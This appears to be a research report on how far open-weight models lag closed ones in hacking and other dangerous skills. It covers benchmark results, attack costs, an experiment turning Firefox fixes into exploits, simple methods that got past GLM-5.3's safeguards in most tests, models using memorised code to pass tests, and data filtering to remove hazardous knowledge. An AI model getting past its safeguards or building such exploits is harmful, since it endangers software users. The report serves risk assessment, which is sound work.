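Which model leads also depends on the test. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 won by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 hard security puzzles. GLM-5.2 got 39% on the puzzles, so it was much closer to the leaders there than in building exploits. It would have looked further behind on an index made up mostly of exploit-building tests, like Epoch AI's, than on one made up of puzzles.

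Leaked test questions could have shortened CAISI's figure, because ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public. On a private test of software engineering, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which it had matched in hacking. Either the public tests overstated GLM-5.2's hacking ability or it was better at hacking than at other software work. AISI's matching result makes it less likely that leaked questions are the whole explanation.

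### Long attacks

Open-weight models do worse relative to closed ones as attacks get longer. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, progress in any kind of long task, including ordinary office work, should help.

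The security company Irregular found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3. Its tests use scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which the model has to choose a way in, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models have completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Those were different sets of scenarios, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months for long attacks, although Irregular did not calculate one.

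A newer test from November shows a smaller gap. The evaluation company Vals AI built two simulated company networks, the harder of which required the model to break into one company and use that access to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals overall, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme. DeepSeek did slightly better on some parts, but on the harder network it achieved 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model achieved 27.

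How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. A skilled criminal can plan the break-in and hand the model one short job at a time, so the four-month lag is probably the relevant one. Someone who can't hack needs a model that will do the whole job alone, and has had to wait longer for one.

### What an attack costs

The open-weight models were also cheaper than the older closed models they matched. AISI compared them at the developers' advertised prices:

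| | Full-length range run | Short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares prices for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on one set of tasks, and for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on another.

The table makes cheap models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro look like better value than they are, for two reasons. The right-hand column covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which adds up on harder tasks. The range column gives the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the Claude models. Even so, at these prices an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the cost of one run with Opus 4.6.

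Later tests had similarly low costs. Vals AI paid $2 to $3 for each attempt with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours, and a researcher spent 20 minutes on it.

The prices in the table are mostly for using a model through a host. An attacker who wants no company to see the requests has to rent or buy chips instead, which is expensive for a large model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. An occasional user with their own chips would pay much more per attack than the listed price, while a criminal group running the model all day could spread the cost over many attacks.

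### The Firefox experiment

Most of these tests use simulated networks or known flaws. Epoch AI instead tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of a browser with 200 million users.

Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before the fixed browser reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to exploit it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page would have been enough to give the attacker a file from a Firefox user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

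The $1,000 leaves out preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in all, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment for the model. A criminal starting from nothing would also have set-up costs, though they would fall with each new attack. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

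The team also spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome and failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. But it shows how much the result depends on the target.

In this experiment, the skill that the lag studies measure worked on real software, which had been in doubt. The experiment does not measure a lag, because Ament and colleagues did not run a closed model alongside GLM-5.3. They note that attacks of this kind previously took considerable expertise and time, or special access to a frontier model.

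### What the tests miss

AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. That helped closed models too, but avoiding detection is a skill that may require the ability to sustain long tasks, which open-weight models have lacked. If so, their lag behind closed models would be longer against a defended company than AISI's figures suggest, though none of these studies tested this.

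A model can also pass a test without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. Irregular planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Such memory would help much less with a program the model had never seen. Irregular had noticed the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem casts more doubt on the scores than on estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

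Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reports that the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in a test by the security company Enclave, for $4.65 in total. It failed on the four targets that had been repaired, as it should. But when Tsarimi checked the attacks, only six had followed the route the testers planned. The other five were still real break-ins, and the route matters only to a tester who wants to know whether the model has one particular skill, not to an attacker.

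Old tests can also hide the lag. Mythos Preview had almost reached the maximum score on CyberGym by June. In August, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym but was far behind it on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result alone would suggest that open-weight models had caught up completely.

CAISI switched off many of the closed models' safeguards before testing their skill, but a criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build exploits when CAISI presented the work as a technical task. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. GLM-5.3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that refuses to help. The lag studies compare only skill, so they understate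 this advantage.

### Whether open-weight models repeated the jump

GLM-5.3 has since repeated the April 2026 jump in exploit building. AISI had warned that its July lag figures could not predict this. Anthropic could barely distinguish GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview, and CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag also places it at the April 2026 level.

It is less clear whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview on long attacks. Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones, and no published result shows an open-weight model doing so. GLM-5.3's result of 3 scenarios out of 13 suggests that it was still well behind, while DeepSeek's results in November suggest that the gap was closing. Neither Irregular nor Vals AI used AISI's range, so the comparison is rough.

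Meanwhile, the closed models have improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

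Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so there is no open-weight score for comparison.

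If the lag of four to seven months applies to this skill too, an open-weight model should be able to solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. It could take longer, because open-weight models have been weakest at long attacks. Their developers may also choose not to compete on hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the company said it had removed hacking data from the model's training because it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking.

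## Whether dangerous skills rise with general ability

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 became better at hacking while also becoming better at programming and much else. If dangerous skills generally improve along with a model's other abilities, the lag in hacking is a fair guide to the lag in other domains. It is a much poorer guide if hacking improved mainly because developers worked on it.

### One factor behind many tests

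A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a mathematics test and a programming test.

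Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904, and researchers now apply the methods that grew out of his work to AI models. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have a variance of 1. Then they look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*. Its variance, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the tests. Since *n* rescaled tests have a total variance of *n*, the component accounts for a share λ/*n* of the variation. If every pair of tests had the same correlation *r*, that share would be

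(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For twelve unrelated tests this comes to 8%, and for twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79 it comes to 81%.

Real data are close to the second figure. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of frontier models that had scores on all twelve tests from one leaderboard, counting one model at two effort settings as two configurations. The average correlation was 0.79, and the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, which is 79.4% of 12. Zhu compared the eigenvalues with thresholds calculated from tables of random numbers. The first was far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second, at 0.91, was below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the tests share only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75% of the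 variation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller share, about half. Its collection of tests was more varied, including video understanding and game playing, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. Both could lower the share. The number of factors is also less certain than Zhu's result suggests. Zhu notes that earlier researchers, using different models and counting rules, found three factors in one case and eight in another.

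The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single factor rather than testing for one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the index uses models that took more than one test to estimate how hard the tests are, then places every model on one scale, much as CAISI does for hacking. The index now combines 41 benchmarks. It is useful for following progress over many years, but a single number can't show that a model is unusually good at one thing.

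### What one number misses

To measure how much a general score misses, Zhu hid the models' results on one test and predicted them from the other eleven. For four tests of paid professional work and tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, though the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. Even then, the typical error was more than two-fifths of a standard deviation. Such predictions are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two of similar strength.

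Epoch's researcher found a second component, only borderline statistically significant, that captures some of the variation the general score does not explain. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer through long tasks but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. This pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on.

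Differences in the models' ages also make the common factor look stronger. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the models are far enough apart in age. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When the effect of date was removed, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 75% to 60%, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be zero.

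Two tests can correlate strongly across models even when open-weight models lag closed ones by much longer on one test than on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equal numbers of closed and open-weight models come out at a steady rate over three years, and that scores on tests A and B rise steadily throughout. If open-weight models trail by 4 months on test A and 12 months on test B, the two tests would still correlate at 0.94 across all the models, because three years of shared progress outweighs the difference between the lags. Even a very strong common factor therefore doesn't show how long a dangerous skill will take to reach open-weight models. Estimating that requires comparing open-weight and closed models in the domain itself.

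### Why the scores rise together

Epoch's post describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want many skills and developers work on all of them.

The difference matters most for skills that few customers want, such as making weapons. In the deep world, models get better at these skills even if nobody works on them. In the contingent world, models stay poor at them, and the third premise, that the new skill has the same causes as the old one, is false for those skills. The post counted the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models of the time were not exceptional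 at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence, though that training might still carry over to other tasks.

The post suggests finding out which world is real by taking an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general ability. Tests of hazardous knowledge come close to this, and researchers had already compared them with general ability for another purpose. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested which safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. The researchers reduced each model's results on ordinary benchmarks to one capabilities score and correlated it with results on the safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability.

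One of the exceptions was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary of the work, calls the measure "weaponization restriction", so a high score means that the model knows little. Scores had a significant negative correlation with general ability, which means that more capable models tended to know more.

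The result supports the third premise, and it comes from dozens of open models, the kind that matter for spread. But the result is old, and the test was an easy kind. A model can learn the facts needed for a multiple-choice question from its training text, whether or not its developer cares about the subject. The result may not hold for long, difficult tasks, where the best evidence again comes from hacking.

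### Mythos Preview's untrained skill

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit software flaws. They say the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

The change was abrupt. Anthropic had the previous model, Opus 4.6, try to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crashes they could cause. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, full control over what the program does next, on ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never reached it.

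Steady progress can produce such a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an exploit takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time will complete about 3% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will complete about 60%. Results on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of an exploit, are consistent with this explanation. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. Mythos Preview took complete control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any of them under the same conditions.

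Nobody outside Anthropic can check how it trained the model, so its account deserves some caution. "Not explicitly" is also a narrow denial, because a model trained on most of the public internet and on programming tasks will encounter plenty of security work. The account is still plausible, for two reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes large gains on many benchmarks at once, as one would expect from a general improvement, and the company was reporting an embarrassing side effect rather than advertising a goal.

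If the account is right, the deep world describes hacking fairly well, at least for a strong enough model. That would strengthen Leicht and Phillips-Robins' case for expecting the same of models trained to do biological research.

### What Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do

Z.ai used similar language about its own model, titling its announcement "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The model card adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. Axios reported, however, that the model had practised cyber tasks during that training.

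*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, partly reconciles the two descriptions. It says that Z.ai deliberately added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that this skill improved as intended, but that the model's ability to build exploits improved more than the company had aimed for. On this account, "emergent" is a fair description of the exploit building but a misleading one of the model's hacking skills as a whole.

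A comparison with Moonshot's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, shows how much Z.ai's training may have contributed. The two models tie at 60 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Z.ai's own results put them side by side on individual tests:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
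| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 59.8 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Complete exploits, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 36 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are almost equal at ordinary programming, but GLM-5.3 completes nearly three times as many exploits. Kimi K3 is 21 points better than the older GLM-5.2 at software engineering but only 8 points better on ExploitBench. General programming skill seems to improve exploit skill a little, and something particular to Z.ai's training seems to have improved it much more.

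Z.ai ran these tests and might have got better performance from its own model than from a rival's. But government testers also found Kimi K3 weak at exploits. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, American and British institutes tested it together in July on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never reached the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 tasks on average. The comparison doesn't show why Kimi K3 is weaker. Moonshot may have deliberately left hacking out of its training, or may not have worked on it.

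Kimi K3 suggests that exploit skill probably doesn't depend on general ability alone, and Mythos Preview, if Anthropic's account is right, suggests that it probably doesn't require targeted training either. Both can be true if a sufficiently capable model picks up the skill without targeted training, while a weaker model can reach it sooner with such training. Targeted training would then affect when a skill spreads more than whether it does. In a domain where nobody trains for the dangerous skill, open-weight models would still get it, but later than they got hacking, once their general ability had risen far enough.

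The most instructive part of the story for biology may be that Z.ai rewarded a respectable skill, finding flaws, and got more of a dangerous one, exploiting them, than it wanted. Companies that want help with drug discovery will reward skill at designing and interpreting experiments. How much dangerous biological skill they also get depends on how closely it is related to the skill they reward, and the two are probably further apart than finding a flaw and exploiting it. Biology also lacks the instant feedback that makes hacking easy to practise.

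### GLM-5.2 across domains

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same tests in several subjects, and the gap between the two models varies greatly by subject. The last column below, calculated from CAISI's figures, is Mythos Preview's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's, with a rough 95% range in brackets. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
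|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.2 (0.6–2.6) |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | 75.3% | 89.6% | 2.8 (1.9–4.1) |
| CTF-Archive: security puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 2.9 (2.1–4.1) |
| ExploitBench: exploit building | 21.4% | 57.2% | 4.9 (4.3–5.6) |
| PortBench: moving programs to another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 5.6 (3.5–9.1) |

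Odds are the natural unit because a given lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. The numbers in the last column range from 1.2 to 5.6, but they would be roughly equal if a single ability explained all the results.

Some of that spread comes from the tests. Both models answer more than 90% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, and their scores differ by about three questions, far too few to measure a gap. Some of the questions they both miss may have faulty answer keys, in which case greater ability wouldn't help. Scores are even closer to the ceiling on the three mathematics contests that CAISI used. Both models scored at least 95% on each, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on one of them. A test that mixes very easy and very hard tasks also pulls the ratio towards 1, because both models pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

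Near-saturated tests hide gaps between models here, just as CyberGym did in hacking. GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up with the frontier on graduate science questions, but it was far behind on tasks that take many steps and leave room to improve. Near-saturated tests can also hide a model's improvement over its predecessor. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, but its score on GPQA Diamond, 91.7%, was almost identical to the one CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

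The ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even at the top of its range, the ratio for graduate science questions is well below the ratio for exploit building. GLM-5.2 may really have been closer to Mythos Preview in scientific knowledge than in long technical work. This would make sense if facts are easier to pass on, through published text or distillation, than the ability to complete a plan.

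The low ratios for science are weak evidence for any conclusion about biological weapons. The two science tests cover physics and chemistry as well as biology, and neither includes planning or correcting laboratory work. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right.

Measured in months, the domains look much closer together. GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and about four months in hacking. The overall figure comes from fifteen benchmarks, including the four for hacking, so the lag on the other eleven was probably a little longer than six months. A forecast based only on the hacking figure would have been two or three months too short for those other subjects, because in this case the open-weight model did relatively well in the dangerous domain.

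### What a model can do and what it will do

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, made one of the few direct comparisons between hacking and biology. In August 2026 it tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and put it only a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in both domains, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is better evidence about biology than any correlation between general tests, because it compares the models on biological tasks. "A few months" is too vague to show whether the two lags are equal, but the result is evidence against open-weight models being years behind in biology.

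SaferAI found a much larger difference in how often the models refused. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the riskiest.

Studies of AI risk often report skills and tendencies together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, assesses cyberoffence and persuasion alongside strategic deception. Breaking into a computer is a skill, but whether a model deceives its users also depends on its tendencies, which need not improve or spread as skills do. If an open-weight model refuses fewer requests than a closed one, that doesn't mean it has caught up in skill, and a model that refuses more may still have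 the skill.

Refusals can also distort measurements of skill. If a closed model declines half the tasks in a test and the testers count those as failures, an open-weight model that attempts everything will seem closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI reduced this problem by switching off the closed models' outer safeguards, but the models' own refusal training remained. The problem is probably worst in biology, where the leading developers are especially strict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did.

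### How far a lag in one domain predicts another

For skills that ordinary training improves, the evidence supports a rough forecast of the lag in months. GLM-5.2's lag in hacking differed from its lag in overall score by about two months. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had the same general ability but were far apart at building exploits. A single developer's choices can evidently shift the lag in one domain away from the general lag, so a forecast for a new domain has to allow for that.

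Hacking has nearly everything that shortens a lag, including a commercial market, automatic feedback and a close relation to programming, which every developer wants to improve. Few other dangerous skills have all of these, so four to seven months is more likely to be the fast end of the range for other domains than the middle. Factual knowledge may be an exception, since a model can absorb it from text without practice.

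For biology, SaferAI's result makes a lag of several months a reasonable starting guess for the questions and planning tasks that a test can contain. It is a much weaker guide to practical laboratory help, which researchers have to measure with people at a bench. Persuasion is even harder to place on the same scale, because its tests measure changes in human opinion, and the strongest model may not be much more persuasive than a weaker one. In that case, a general lag of six months could mean almost no lag in persuasion.

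## Whether a dangerous skill can be left out of an open model

Moonshot tried to leave hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data from its training. If developers can successfully leave out other dangerous skills this way, the fourth premise, that nobody will hold the next skill back more effectively than they held back hacking, may well be false. Their success depends largely on whether the skill is *separable*, meaning that a developer can leave it out without much loss to the model's other abilities.

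How easily a dangerous skill can be left out probably differs by domain. Hazardous biology rests partly on specialised papers about pathogens, which most users never need. Hacking, however, overlaps with ordinary programming. According to KrASIA, Z.ai thinks the skills a model uses to understand and debug complex code may also help it find weaknesses in that code. Persuasion also overlaps with ordinary conversation, and few people would want an assistant that couldn't make a clear argument or notice what they cared about.

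In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspected that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. If this is right, biology is the best candidate for filtering and persuasion the worst, with hacking somewhere between them because it takes some specialised knowledge and a great deal of general skill.

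### How data filtering works

*Data filtering* means removing dangerous material from the text a model trains on, so that the model never learns it. Training a finished model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it out again. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for biology in four steps:

1. They took 24,453 documents on hazardous topics, which other researchers had collected for the WMDP test, and had a language model draw up a list of key terms from them.
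2. A program searched every document in the training set for those terms. About 92% contained too few to matter and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to be hazardous. This step rescues harmless documents that happen to mention pathogens.
4. The program removed the documents that scored above a threshold, and the team trained new models from scratch on what was left.

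The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing that went into training. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it filtered the main body of text with the word list alone, dropping every document the list caught, about 8% of the total. It used the classifier only in one version of the final stage of training, where the classifier cut the share of documents removed from about 9% to 5%.

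### What the filtered models lacked

Each model had 6.9 billion weights. On the WMDP biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They also scored below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, although other methods lowered those scores further. O'Brien and colleagues had first removed questions that a model could answer without reading them, a sensible precaution, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. They saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

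The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after the original training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

This is not much protection in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run several thousand, and their own attempt took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They thought good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP test and its datasets cost over $200,000 to build, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the information a weapon maker would need. So filtering may do more to stop an amateur than a well-funded group with its own experts.

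Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material, helped here, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

This matters because current models can search the web. Still, a person who can find the right paper with a search engine gets little extra help from a model that repeats it. The team also chose questions that a non-expert could answer easily given the summary, so the test shows only that filtered models can find answers in text they are given. A much stronger model might combine many papers that a novice couldn't follow. Filtering would do little to prevent that, because the ability comes from general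 reasoning.

### Larger models, and hacking

GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it matters whether filtering still works on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering works better as models grow. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering can remove one medical sentence from a news article and keep the rest.

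Token filtering reduced the medical knowledge of the largest model tested, which had 1.8 billion weights, to what an unfiltered model would have learned with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents had the effect of only about a 30-fold cut in computing. Token filtering also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not of other sciences. Less encouragingly, larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover the lost knowledge.

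Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested filtering on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They compared each filtered model with an ordinary model that had learned from everything. Write *L*(*s*) for the ordinary model's error in predicting text on a subject after *s* steps of training, and *S* for the step at which it reached its final error. If a filtered model's error is *e*, its *compute ratio* is

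*L*⁻¹(*e*) / *S*.

A ratio of 0.3 means that the filtered model predicts virology papers about as well as the ordinary model did 30% of the way through training. Filtered models had a ratio of 0.99 on general text. The ratio on the excluded subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, probably because small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text.

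Those results depend on the developer identifying all the dangerous text. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, so that the filter let it through, the ratio on the excluded subjects was 0.85, meaning the models had lost very little. An alternative method did better, with a ratio of 0.60. It steers what a model learns about each dangerous subject into a separate small module, which the developer can delete. A company could in principle publish the weights without the virology module and still sell the full model to approved drug researchers.

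There is little evidence on whether hacking skill can be left out of an open model. Roland and colleagues filtered out research papers on cybersecurity and measured how well the models predicted such papers, but did not test whether the models could break into computer systems. A model could be bad at predicting security papers and still be good at finding bugs. The researchers also warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a wanted one when the two overlap substantially.

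How cleanly a skill can be removed may depend on how the model stores it, as well as on the subject. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that mix their skills together to different degrees. With two of three methods of removing knowledge after training, the model that mixed its skills most lost about four times as much wanted ability as those that mixed them least. Developers might therefore be able to make overlapping skills easier to separate, though the experiment didn't involve filtering.

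*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result itself. It notes that even a perfect filter guarantees only that the weights carry no information from the excluded documents. A model may still learn much of what the dangerous task needs from harmless text. The researchers also rewrote some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its output, which made it slower to retrain than the filtered model. Slow retraining therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. But this doesn't affect the filtered models' chance-level scores before retraining, which are better evidence that the knowledge was gone.

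### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and without hints neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

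Much of the biology version's improvement came from no longer refusing to answer and from better use of a web browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. The comparison therefore reflects the model's refusals and tools more than how easily people can add each skill, so it doesn't show that biology is the more dangerous domain to leave in an open model.

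Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Removing security papers from the training text would not have changed those weaknesses, and it may not help much with stronger models either. GLM-5.3's gains came entirely from further training, which suggests that a model can learn much of the skill through practice. That training is too expensive for an ordinary criminal but not for another developer.

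The researchers also looked for an effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biological sources. It had not halved o4-mini's biology text, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This is only weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving the text still leaves much of it in. Roland and colleagues' models also lost little ability when half the dangerous text got through, so careless filtering may give almost no protection.

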